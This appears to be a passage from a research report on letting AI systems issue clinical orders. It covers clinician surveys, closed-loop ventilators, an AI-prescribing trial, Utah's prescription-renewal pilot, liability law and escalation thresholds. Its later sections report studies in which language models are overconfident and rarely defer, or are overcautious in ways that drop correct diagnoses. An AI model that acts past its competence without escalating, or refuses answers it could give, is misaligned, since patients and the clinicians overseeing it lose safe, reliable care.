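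Nurses and physicians may differ over autonomy because AI could affect the two professions in opposite ways. Nurses who normally wait for a physician may be able to do more if they can consult an AI, as the head of nurse education interviewed by Bienefeld and colleagues hoped. Physicians may see the same system as interfering with decisions they used to make themselves. Elsevier's published results do not explain the difference, and they do not cover AI that gives orders. If the system decides and nurses only carry out the decision, their autonomy could shrink.

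Nurses were optimistic about the future, but only 42% called current tools trustworthy. Forty-one percent said their views were rarely or never reflected in decisions about AI, while only 19% of physicians thought nurses' views were left out. A hospital that introduces delegation without consulting nurses could easily miss the practical reasons they might refuse an order.

### What nurses' organisations want

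National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, is among the strongest critics of hospital AI. In *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, it rejects algorithms that replace nurses' expertise and hands-on care, and warns that a model's mistakes could put nurses' licences at risk. It welcomes technology that supports nurses' skills.

The union surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Sixty percent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Forty percent of nurses in hospitals that used scores to predict patients' outcomes or complications said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgment. Twenty-nine percent of those in hospitals where devices assessed things like pain and wounds said they could not change the result.

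Healthcare Brew describes the 40% as unable to "override" predictions, which is a stronger claim, because a nurse who cannot edit a risk score may still be free to ignore it. The distinction matters less with an A3 system, because a score she cannot correct could trigger an order.

The union was campaigning for a pause on AI in health care when it published these figures, and members with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is among all nurses, but it suggests that some hospitals give nurses no way to correct the software.

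Nurses seemed much more positive about AI in another survey from the same period. The American Nurses Foundation surveyed 5,033 US nurses in March 2024, and McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI* reports that about two thirds thought AI could be very helpful across a range of uses. They worried most about diagnosis and clinical decision support, which 38% rated very risky, compared with 18% for improving productivity.

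McKinsey, a consulting firm that urges hospitals to redesign nursing around AI, surveyed more than 500 US nurses. According to *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, over 80% thought AI could improve patient care at least somewhat, but only 16% expected a significant improvement. Their most common concern was whether AI's output was accurate.

These results are compatible with the union's, because the union's survey was mostly about systems that employers had already installed, while the other two were mostly about what AI could do. Nurses could expect AI to help patients and still distrust the systems their hospitals installed.

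The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that calls its health care work "action-oriented", takes a position closer to the union's. Its November report, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), draws on focus groups with nurses. It opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real experiences, whose 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift includes looking for errors in AI-generated orders. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for mistakes.

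The report cites the union's survey and a Scientific American article for that claim, so it is not fully independent of those sources. The three tools it examines in depth handle scheduling, patient monitoring and charting, not treatment, so it is better evidence of how AI changes nurses' work than of how nurses respond when software orders a drug.

The American Nurses Association's *AI in Nursing Practice* is less hostile to AI but also says that nurses must remain "the accountable decision-makers for patient care". The association wants nurses to help shape the technology. Experts it convened in April 2026 warned about over-reliance and unclear accountability.

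Some nurses have sought formal protection. New York City nurses negotiated safeguards against AI in their contracts after a strike in early 2026, Axios reports. In California, the Legislature passed two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. As amended in April, one of these bills, California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), requires health facilities to tell staff that they may override decision support when their own judgment calls for it, provided they act within their scope of practice. The union says the bill also protects staff from retaliation.

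Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the effort to give a doctor or nurse the final say. According to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), they argued that the definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used.

A right to override would have helped Hart, who needed only to stop the fluid until a physician could choose another treatment. It would be less help to the nurse at 3 a.m., because refusing the norepinephrine would still leave her patient untreated.

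## Systems that already act without approval of each case

Most surveys ask clinicians to judge AI systems they have never used, but some hospital devices already change a patient's treatment without anyone approving each change. Closed-loop ventilation is the best established example, and more than half the intensive care units in a 2011 European survey used it. At a Chinese transplant hospital, most physicians let an algorithm prescribe an immunosuppressant, although they could overrule it. Both cases suggest that clinicians accept more automation in practice than the surveys imply, but both involved trained specialists and closely monitored patients.

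### How a closed-loop ventilator works

A ventilator pushes air and oxygen into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. In an ordinary mode, only a nurse or physician changes its settings, but in a closed-loop mode the ventilator measures how the patient responds and changes some of the settings itself.

SmartCare/PS, made by the German company Dräger, is for patients who are recovering and can start their own breaths. The ventilator adds a push to each breath, known as pressure support, and the aim is to reduce it until the patient can manage without the machine. It works roughly like this:

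1. A clinician enters the patient's weight, the type of breathing tube and any relevant illness, such as chronic lung disease, and switches the mode on.
2. The ventilator measures the breathing rate, the size of each breath and the carbon dioxide in the exhaled air.
3. Every few minutes, it compares the averages with a target range. For a typical adult, this means 15 to 30 breaths a minute, breaths of at least 300 mL and exhaled carbon dioxide below 55 mmHg.
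4. If the patient is breathing too fast, the ventilator raises the pressure support a little. If the readings stay in range, it lowers the support.
5. Once the support is low, the ventilator tests whether the patient can cope at that level. If so, it displays a message suggesting that staff consider taking the patient off the machine.

Staff still choose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, set the alarms, and can switch the mode off at any time. On Liu and Liu's scale, the device works at two levels. It adjusts pressure support by itself within set limits (A3) but only advises on removing the ventilator (A1), a much more serious step.

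With Adaptive Support Ventilation (ASV), made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, staff choose how much air the patient should get each minute. For a man with an ideal weight of 70 kg, the standard setting is 7 litres, which could be 14 breaths of 500 mL or 20 breaths of 350 mL. The ventilator measures how easily the lungs fill and empty, works out which combination of breath size and rate takes the least effort, and adjusts its pressure and rate to match. It can't exceed the pressure limit staff have set.

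Neither mode can detect why a patient is breathing fast. If he is in pain, SmartCare will give him more breathing support when he needs a painkiller, so a nurse has to recognize the pain.

### What the 2011 survey shows about acceptance

Rose, Blackwood and colleagues (2011), in *Decisional responsibility for mechanical ventilation and weaning*, surveyed nurse managers of adult intensive care units in eight European countries. Of the 586 units, 319 (about 55%) used SmartCare/PS, ASV or one of two other automated modes. ASV was the mode that most often ran for more than half the time.

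The survey also covered which changes nurses made without consulting a physician:

| Change to the ventilator | Units where nurses made it independently |
|---|---|
| Lowering the oxygen | 68% |
| Raising pressure support | 55% |
| Changing the breathing rate | 50% |
| Switching to another mode | 40% |
| Raising the pressure between breaths | 25% |

Nurses already adjusted pressure support in over half the units, so automating it took little away from physicians. Physicians were more involved in choosing the first settings, which the automated modes leave largely to people. This fits LaRocco and colleagues' survey, in which prescribers were more willing to let AI continue a treatment than start one.

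The 55% measures use, not trust or acceptability. One manager answered for each unit, after consulting senior colleagues if possible, and a unit counted even if use was rare. One of the four modes, proportional assist ventilation, mainly amplifies the patient's own effort, so it decides fairly little.

Theilen and colleagues' more recent survey, mostly of physicians, did measure attitudes, and a large majority accepted automatic ventilator adjustment. Together, the two surveys make it likely that many intensive care staff are comfortable with a machine making this kind of decision. Neither survey covers nurses or physicians on ordinary wards, who seldom see these devices.

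### An algorithm that prescribes after a transplant

The Institute of Hematology in Tianjin, China, has tested an algorithm on a more serious decision. After a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body. Severe cases of this graft-versus-host disease can be fatal. Ruxolitinib, a drug that dampens the immune system, may prevent the disease, but it can lower blood counts and make infections more likely, so physicians would like to give it only to the patients who need it.

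The algorithm, daGOAT, estimates each patient's risk and updates the estimate as new results arrive. In slightly simplified form, the formula in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* (2022) is:

φ(t) = ρ(z) + Σ θₖ(xₖ(τ), τ)

Here φ(t) is the patient's score on day t, and a higher score means a greater risk of severe disease over the next 14 days. ρ(z) is a fixed amount based on the patient and the transplant. Each later measurement xₖ, such as a laboratory result, contributes an amount θₖ. The sum covers only the last 14 days, so a worrying result stops affecting the score after two weeks. The contribution also depends on the day τ, so the same result can affect the score more at one stage of recovery than at another.

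The registry record *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) describes a trial with 115 patients in which the hospital used the score to set treatment. Patients at high predicted risk were to get 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day, those at moderate risk 2.5 mg, and those at low risk only the usual preventive treatment. If a patient's neutrophils (infection-fighting white cells) fell very low, the dose could be halved or the drug stopped until they recovered.

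Chen and Gale (2026), in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*, summarise what appears to be the same trial, which Chen and other colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The AI monitored more than 140 changing variables. Most physicians and patients agreed to let it prescribe, even though they were free to change or decline its prescriptions. Chen and Gale do not say what proportion agreed.

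Starting ruxolitinib after a transplant means newly prescribing a high-risk drug to a complex patient. Almost none of LaRocco and colleagues' American prescribers would let AI do that without sign-off. The Chinese physicians may have been more willing because they kept a veto. They were also specialists at the hospital where the model was developed, working in a trial their patients had agreed to join.

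The task may also have helped, because nobody can weigh 140 variables by hand. Chen and Gale cite an earlier study in which cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient to judge whether a transplant was appropriate for breast cancer, but their recommendations depended on only three or four. A physician who knows she relies on so few facts might defer to an algorithm on the 140-variable task, but not on potassium, where she can easily check the answer.

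The 2025 paper's title calls the AI "autonomous", but daGOAT probably belongs at A2, human-confirmed execution. Chen and Gale write that current rules in most jurisdictions require physicians to ratify AI recommendations. If the prescriptions instead took effect unless someone objected, the system would be at A3, and the physicians' agreement would mean less, because a physician who never looked at a prescription would count as agreeing to it.

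Chen and Gale do not see such systems as a replacement for absent physicians. They distinguish AI that mainly helps weaker physicians catch up from AI that mainly makes strong ones better. If skilled physicians score 70 out of 100 and less skilled ones 50, a system of the first kind might raise them to 80 and 70, and one of the second kind to 90 and 60. Chen and Gale argue that the most sophisticated systems will be of the second kind, because only skilled physicians can judge the recommendations well enough to use them safely. If they are right, daGOAT is a poor precedent for using AI on a ward with no physician.

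The registered trial had no comparison group, so it could not show by itself whether the algorithm improved patients' outcomes. Syfrah, a website that tracks trials, lists a planned phase 3 trial to test whether ruxolitinib helps patients whom daGOAT rates at intermediate or high risk. The listing gives 438 participants and says recruitment had not started at the time. A positive result would not show whether physicians need to approve each prescription.

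### Prescription renewals in Utah

Outside hospitals, Utah has nearly removed physician approval for some prescription renewals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI service called Doctronic to renew any of about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from starting a new drug, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances.

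The pilot is designed to relax human review in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review 250 requests for each group of medicines before the AI sends them, then check another 1,000 afterward. After that, the system works alone and involves a clinician only when its rules require it. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that physicians were still reviewing every order in July and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

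The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. A physician may have reviewed some of those it completed, so the number of independent renewals could be much smaller. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 13 of the renewals reviewed by September, two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

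Many physicians objected even to this limited use. Perrone reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt in March. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote that it was concerned about any AI approving renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. A renewal can depend on recent symptoms and blood tests. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no public evidence that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

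Utah has continued anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. That shows interest among the people who run those systems, but their physicians may feel differently.

### Why AI agents in health care stay under supervision

Most newer AI agents in health care have far less freedom than a closed-loop ventilator. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) examines why, using interviews with 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025. Few were practising clinicians. Most were researchers, students, executives or consultants, and the two listed as clinical end users were a nurse practitioner and a medical student. The study is therefore better evidence of why developers and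 hospitals limit AI's autonomy than of what ward staff would accept.

Nearly every participant said current systems needed human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings, which is true only if closed-loop ventilators don't count as AI. The participants were thinking mainly of systems built on language models. The Utah pilot began within weeks of the last interviews, although it too started with a physician approving every request.

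Liability was one reason for the tight limits. One professor said a surgeon may not trust a tool because surgeons are "on the hook" for what happens. Another reason was inconsistency. The founder of an AI company said clinicians want the same input to give the same output every time. A professor of medicine described asking a system which clinical trials a patient was eligible for and getting four one time and none another. Newer models may be more consistent, but a clinician would still need evidence of that for the particular task.

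Participants also doubted that anyone knew how to test a system with no human checking it, especially one with several agents. The professor of medicine thought a given error rate could be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. This is a reason not to start with the norepinephrine decision.

The successful uses either carried little risk or required a clinician's approval. One assistant helped program deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. It cut programming time from 15 minutes to five per patient, and the clinician still reviewed its settings before they took effect. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, a viewpoint article from June 2026, likewise describes current agents as substantially supervised by people.

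### How far the ventilator is a precedent

Supporters of delegation could point out that if staff let a machine control a patient's breathing, they have no good reason to object to one that orders potassium. But several features of the ventilator make it easier to accept, and the decisions on the 3 a.m. ward share only some of them:

| | Closed-loop ventilator | Potassium order | Norepinephrine order |
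|---|---|---|---|
| What a clinician has already decided | To ventilate this patient and use this mode | The hospital's general limits, but nothing for this patient | The hospital's general limits, but nothing for this patient |
| What the system needs to know | Mostly what its own sensors measure | Potassium, kidney function, urine output and what is already in the drip | Why the blood pressure is low |
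| When a mistake shows | Often within minutes | At the next blood test, perhaps hours later | Perhaps not for hours, as the pressure may rise anyway |
| Who is nearby | Usually a nurse with one or two patients | One nurse for the whole ward | One nurse for the whole ward |

Potassium management is the closer match to the ventilator because a system applying the hospital's existing protocol would have one task and a few inputs that staff could check themselves. Feedback would be slower, but a repeat blood test would usually reveal a mistake.

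Blood pressure responds quickly to norepinephrine, but the response can mislead. A system that monitored only blood pressure could record a success while the patient was bleeding internally. A ventilator can go wrong in a similar way by giving more support to a patient in pain, but the nurse at the bedside can usually see the patient's distress, which is easier to notice than internal bleeding.

A general AI system differs even more from a ventilator. Closed-loop ventilator modes follow fixed rules for one task, and manufacturers had been selling them for years by the time of the 2011 survey. A language model can take on hundreds of tasks, and good results on one are weak evidence of how it will perform on another. Its developer may also replace it with a new version within months, so a hospital might never use one version long enough to gain similar experience with it.

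Staff may also have accepted closed-loop ventilation because they got used to it. If so, opposition to AI orders could fade too once nurses and physicians had worked with them for a few years. The available studies cannot rule this out, because none followed the same staff from before a closed-loop device arrived until after it became routine. Devices that staff disliked have also probably gone out of use, so attitudes toward the remaining ones would overstate how well staff accept closed-loop devices in general.

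## Who is held responsible when the AI decides

When an AI's prescription harms a patient, American prescribers hold organisations more responsible than individuals. Physicians and nurses elsewhere, however, expect to be blamed themselves, even when the AI only advises them. Recent American and European rules govern which AI systems hospitals may use, but they do not establish who is responsible for a wrong order.

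### Four kinds of responsibility

People can mean at least four things by "responsible". One is causing harm, which includes contributing to it by failing to act. Another is blame, the judgment that someone acted wrongly, which usually depends on what that person could have known and done. A third is legal liability, which means that a court can order someone to pay compensation or can punish them. Liability does not always require blame, since a hospital usually has to pay when its employees' negligence injures a patient, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A fourth is the duty to answer, which means explaining a decision to the patient or family and correcting whatever went wrong.

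Suppose that at 3 a.m. the AI system orders norepinephrine for the third patient under bounded delegated action (A3 on Liu and Liu's scale), and the nurse starts it. His blood pressure improves, so nobody looks for bleeding, and he dies of a haemorrhage at 6 a.m. The table gives a rough view of who is responsible in each sense, though the law varies between countries:

| | Caused the harm? | Fair to blame? | Legally liable? | Duty to answer? |
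|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Partly, as she started the drug | Only if she missed something a ward nurse should notice, such as blood in a drain | Perhaps, if her care fell below the usual standard | For how she gave the drug and watched the patient |
| Absent physician | Only by being elsewhere | Not for attending another emergency | Perhaps, if the law treats the physician as supervising the system | For very little, though the family may expect a full explanation |
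| Hospital | Partly, as it installed the system, set the limits and staffed the night | Yes, if its managers could have foreseen the danger | The likeliest to have to pay | For the limits, the staffing and the choice to delegate |
| Developer | Partly, if the software overlooked signs of bleeding | Yes, if it knew of the weakness and kept quiet | Perhaps, under the law on faulty products | For how the software works and what tests it passed |

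The nurse caused the death most directly, but she had little chance of preventing it, so blaming her would usually be unfair. She would have a better chance with the first patient's potassium, which is easier for her to check. Harm from withholding the second patient's tablet would be the hardest to trace to anyone, since nobody gave him anything.

### How prescribers divide the responsibility

The prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues, most of whom opposed AI prescribing without sign-off, also judged four cases in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. They rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator, the hospital or health system, the overseeing clinician, and the patient, who had consented to the use of AI.

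| AI's confidence | What the AI did | Organisations compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Acted without telling the clinician | Rated higher (p < 0.001) |
| High | Acted without telling the clinician | Rated higher (p < 0.001) |
| Low | Escalated; the clinician agreed and recorded why | Rated higher, but by the smallest margin (p = 0.017) |
| High | Escalated; the clinician agreed and recorded why | Rated higher (p < 0.001) |

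Patients received the lowest rating in all four cases, so these clinicians did not think that consenting to AI makes a patient responsible for its mistakes.

The comparison between organisations and individuals averages the clinician's rating with the patient's, so it may make clinicians look less responsible than respondents thought they were. If the three organisations each scored 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 1, the organisations would average 3 and the individuals 2.5, even though the clinician scored highest. According to a caption in the paper, organisations were rated higher in every scenario "except when the agent escalates". That contradicts the main text, unless the caption compares the organisations with the clinician alone.

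The AI's confidence slightly affected how respondents assigned responsibility. When the AI had acted alone, respondents gave the organisations behind it 0.29 points more responsibility if it had been highly confident. LaRocco and colleagues suggest that respondents saw a confident mistake as a worse design failure than an uncertain one. When a clinician had agreed with the AI, respondents gave the clinician 0.16 points less responsibility if the AI had been highly confident.

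LaRocco and colleagues take the second result to mean that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know the AI's output is uncertain and can make a real judgment of their own. Less reassuringly, respondents may also have been excusing automation bias in a colleague who trusted AI output that seemed certain. Both differences are small on a scale of 0 to 5 and come from exploratory comparisons.

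The cases in which the AI acted alone resemble A3, and those in which a clinician agreed resemble human-confirmed execution (A2). The 3 a.m. case fits neither very well, because the system might escalate properly but get no reply, and the clinician would have received a warning without being able to act on it. The survey also left out the nurse who gives the drug. The questionnaire used only the word "responsibility", which LaRocco and colleagues treat as liability, but respondents could have understood it as cause or blame.

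The written comments were more clearly about liability, the main concern among the 67 respondents who left one. One respondent would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes. Another wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." LaRocco and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would still accept more responsibility if they had less time with a case than they wanted, as is normal on a night shift.

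### Clinicians expect the blame to reach them

Some healthcare workers also fear being blamed for AI that only supports their decisions. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals about AI decision support between November 2025 and February 2026. Some participants had never used it.

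A psychiatrist thought he would probably be liable if he followed bad AI advice, because he was the clinician on record. He did not know whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too, and said Jordanian law did not settle the question. A cardiologist thought he could be blamed either way, which he said was "not a level playing field." If he overruled the AI and the patient did badly, people would ask why he had not followed it, but if he followed it and it was wrong, he would still be responsible as the professional.

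The nurse at 3 a.m. could face the same problem with less power to resolve it. If she refuses to start norepinephrine and the patient dies of low blood pressure, the hospital may ask why she ignored the system. If she starts it and he bleeds to death, it may ask why she did not examine him more carefully. An intensive care nurse in the Jordanian study described a similar position among doctors: "Nurses carry risk but not authority." She was talking about a doctor's order based on AI advice, which a nurse can at least dispute with the doctor.

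Several participants wanted defined responsibilities for developers, hospitals and clinicians, with legal protection for clinicians who follow a validated system in good faith. Without such rules, many would stick to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. This protection would help nurses, but it could also encourage them to follow the system without checking, because following it would be legally safer than refusing. Protecting reasonable refusals as well would avoid this.

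Uncertainty about liability also matters to American physicians. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 1,419 physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of physicians made them their top choice. Monitoring products after release came second, at 3.4. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among the features physicians most wanted in an AI tool.

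This lead is modest, because random answers would have given every action an average rank of 4. The ranking also does not show which liability rule physicians want. Some may want developers to pay for mistakes, while others may accept liability if their insurance covers it. Most of these physicians used AI for paperwork and summaries, so few were probably thinking about independent treatment decisions.

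Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. All seven thought AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers, and some argued that physicians should stay responsible for decisions because the law holds them accountable. One said, "In the end, the doctor must be liable for their decisions."

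That argument works for decision support, where the doctor makes the decision. It is weaker against delegation, because an order the AI issued while the doctor was unavailable is not the doctor's decision in any ordinary sense. Legislators could also change who is liable. Current law is therefore a good reason for physicians to be careful today, but it does little to show that AI should never decide.

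German physicians were already divided over responsibility for AI decisions before current AI arrived. *Future Medical Artificial Intelligence Application Requirements and Expectations of Physicians* (Maassen, Fritsch and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 303 physicians at eight university hospitals between June and October 2019. Respondents split nearly in half on the question, although 91.1% agreed that AI needs scientific evaluation before routine use. The scale had no neutral option, so some on each side may have been undecided.

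### What American and European law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its revised guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which decision support is exempt. Congress set four conditions for the exemption in 2016:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or test results.
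3. It supports a health professional's decision. According to the CITI Program, a research training provider, the FDA takes this to mean that the software must not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A system at A3 could hardly meet the last two conditions, because it acts before any professional has judged the case. LaRocco and colleagues also say that autonomous agents fall under FDA regulation, and reported in June 2026 that the FDA had not yet cleared any autonomous AI prescribing service. Even an advisory system might need clearance if it analyzes patterns in continuous monitor readings. The potassium advice is therefore more likely to be exempt than advice based on the third patient's changing blood pressure.

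The new guidance is more lenient in one respect. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments. The FDA will now also leave alone software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is quicker to use at night, but a tired physician may be less likely to think of alternatives.

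These rules determine which products need the FDA's permission, but not who compensates a patient. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 238, would go further by letting an AI system qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and the bill tracker Modern Action still listed it as in committee in late August 2026. The bill's two conditions don't determine who would be liable for a bad prescription. An AI system has no money or licence to lose, so a person or an organisation would still have to answer for what it prescribed.

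European law focuses more on the people who supervise AI. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which can include AI in medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to override or reverse its output and to stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. These rules don't require anyone to approve each decision in advance, so a system at A3 could in principle comply.

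The hospital has the harder requirement to meet at night. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". A ward nurse who already replaces potassium under a standing order could plausibly meet that standard for the first patient. The hospital would probably need a critical care physician on the telephone for the third patient's norepinephrine.

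These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The European Union's text of that law contains two further exceptions:

- Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.
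- The European Commission can limit some duties, including the one in Article 14, where rules for a particular product already give equal or better protection. The hospital's duty to assign competent people is not among those it can limit.

A hospital could therefore install a system in early 2028 and use it for years without these duties applying, though frequent updates to the underlying model might count as a significant change.

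### Can anyone answer for a decision nobody reviewed?

Clinicians' worries about liability suggest a general argument against delegation:

1. A person should answer for a decision only if he or she could have reviewed it.
2. When an AI decides alone and no physician is available, nobody with the right training could have reviewed the decision.
3. So nobody should answer for it.

Few people would accept that conclusion when a patient has died, so someone who believes both premises would probably think hospitals should not let AI make such decisions.

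Hospitals already assign responsibility for treatment that no physician reviewed in advance, through standing orders. If the potassium limit in a standing order is wrong, the senior staff who approved the limit are responsible for it, even though they never saw the patient. A hospital could likewise name the people who approved an AI system's limits.

The comparison is imperfect because a nurse who follows a standing order still decides whether it fits the patient. The senior staff can also read every line of the order and foresee most of its consequences. They can do the same for software that applies a fixed potassium protocol, and the developer can answer for whether it does so correctly. The senior staff cannot foresee how a general AI system will judge whether the third patient is bleeding. The reply therefore works well for potassium but much less well for norepinephrine.

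The first premise is also more convincing for blame than for other kinds of responsibility. It would be unfair to blame a physician who was at another emergency for an order she never saw. But a hospital can owe compensation for a tired resident's mistake even if no manager reviewed it, and it should have to explain how the mistake happened. So the argument is a good reason to protect the nurse and the absent physician, but it does not excuse the hospital that chose to delegate or the developer that sold the system.

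LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to why the AI was uncertain. If the evidence does not favour one treatment, they would hold the clinician who made the final choice responsible for the outcome. If the system had too little data on similar patients, they would hold the developer responsible for letting it act outside its competence. Overnight, the AI may act without a clinician making the final choice, so the hospital would have to answer for the difficult cases too.

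The physician could still be held responsible for the AI's overnight orders if she has to sign them the next morning, as practitioners do for standing orders. A court or a family might take her signature as approval of decisions she had no chance to stop. The hospital could avoid some of this confusion by recording separately who set the system's limits, who gave the drug and when a physician first saw the order.

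## Conditions under which clinicians would accept delegation

Most prescribers in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues would not permit AI to prescribe unless it escalated low-confidence cases. Clinicians in other studies also want a veto, reasons they can check, local testing, training and a record of what the AI did. No study has shown that meeting these conditions would persuade most clinicians to let AI decide alone. Escalation also depends on someone being free to take the case, which may not be true at 3 a.m.

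### Escalation and calibration

An AI system can attach a confidence to each decision, such as a 98% chance that an order is right. A hospital can then set a threshold, say 95%, below which the system escalates the decision to a clinician. This protects patients only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the orders it rates at 98% are right.

Suppose two systems each consider 1,000 potassium orders and each get 56 wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

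| | Calibrated system | Overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders rated at 98% | 800, of which 16 are wrong | 950, of which 46 are wrong |
| Orders rated at 80% | 200, of which 40 are wrong | 50, of which 10 are wrong |
| Wrong orders carried out | 16 | 46 |
| Wrong orders passed to a clinician | 40 | 10 |

The systems are equally accurate overall, but the overconfident one carries out almost three times as many wrong orders. However, 160 of the 200 orders that the calibrated system escalates are right, so the clinician gets four unnecessary calls for every useful one.

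Effective escalation requires more than calibration. A system that rated every order at 94.4% would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would stop either all orders or none. A system can also be calibrated on average but overconfident for particular groups of patients. If 40 of the 800 high-confidence orders were for dialysis patients, and those orders contained 10 of the 16 errors, the system would be right only 75% of the time for those patients while reporting 98%. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on AI confidence in medicine, cites research in which such uneven calibration made deferral harmful for under-represented conditions, although the average looked good.

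LaRocco and colleagues asked prescribers how much an escalation mechanism would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing. Of the 135 who answered, 67.4% chose the strongest of four answers: "I would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it." The question had no answer for people who would refuse even with escalation, so the 67.4% may include an unknown number who opposed AI prescribing altogether.

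The prescribers also compared the safety of two agents with that of an agent that never escalates, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning about the same. The calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so they considered unreliable escalation worse than none. In the example, however, the overconfident system still catches 10 errors that a system without escalation would carry out. It would do more harm only if staff checked its orders less because they expected it to stop when necessary, which is plausible on a busy night. The questionnaire defined the mechanism only as halting below a threshold and did not explain calibration, so some respondents may simply have thought "uncalibrated" sounded like a faulty instrument.

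Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set the threshold. A combined 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or another body above the individual clinician, but no single option had a majority.

Current models may not reliably stop when they should. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three language models 50 synthetic patient cases, each at four levels of completeness. For each of the 200 versions, a model could give a diagnosis, request one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose different options in 137 of the 200, so a hospital that changed models could see a very different number of escalations.

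Yang and Wu also tested one of the models, Qwen, with only two choices, deciding or abstaining. Adding the option to ask reduced its correct diagnoses from 105 to 78 but its wrong ones only from 32 to 30, so the extra caution mostly removed correct diagnoses. The test covered diagnoses rather than treatments, and stronger models were already available. But a model can also be too ready to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a human expert would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered medical questions, and the AI abstained on only five of those 38.

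### An ambiguous case or an unfamiliar one

Some cases are ambiguous because the evidence supports more than one treatment. Experts with all the facts could still disagree, and more training data would not help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the system has seen too few similar patients to learn an answer that a specialist might know, and more data can reduce it.

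Replacing the first patient's potassium could involve either kind of uncertainty. The choice would be ambiguous if giving it by mouth and giving it through a drip were both reasonable. But if he had a rare inherited disorder that makes the kidneys waste potassium, a system trained mostly on patients without the disorder might have little basis for choosing a dose.

LaRocco and colleagues described one case of each kind, without the technical names, and 59.8% of prescribers thought that they called for fundamentally different approaches. Another 22.7% would have reviewed both in the same way. The prescribers also chose what the screen should show when the AI escalated each case:

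| What the screen should show | Several drugs are defensible | The AI has rarely seen such a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's data, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

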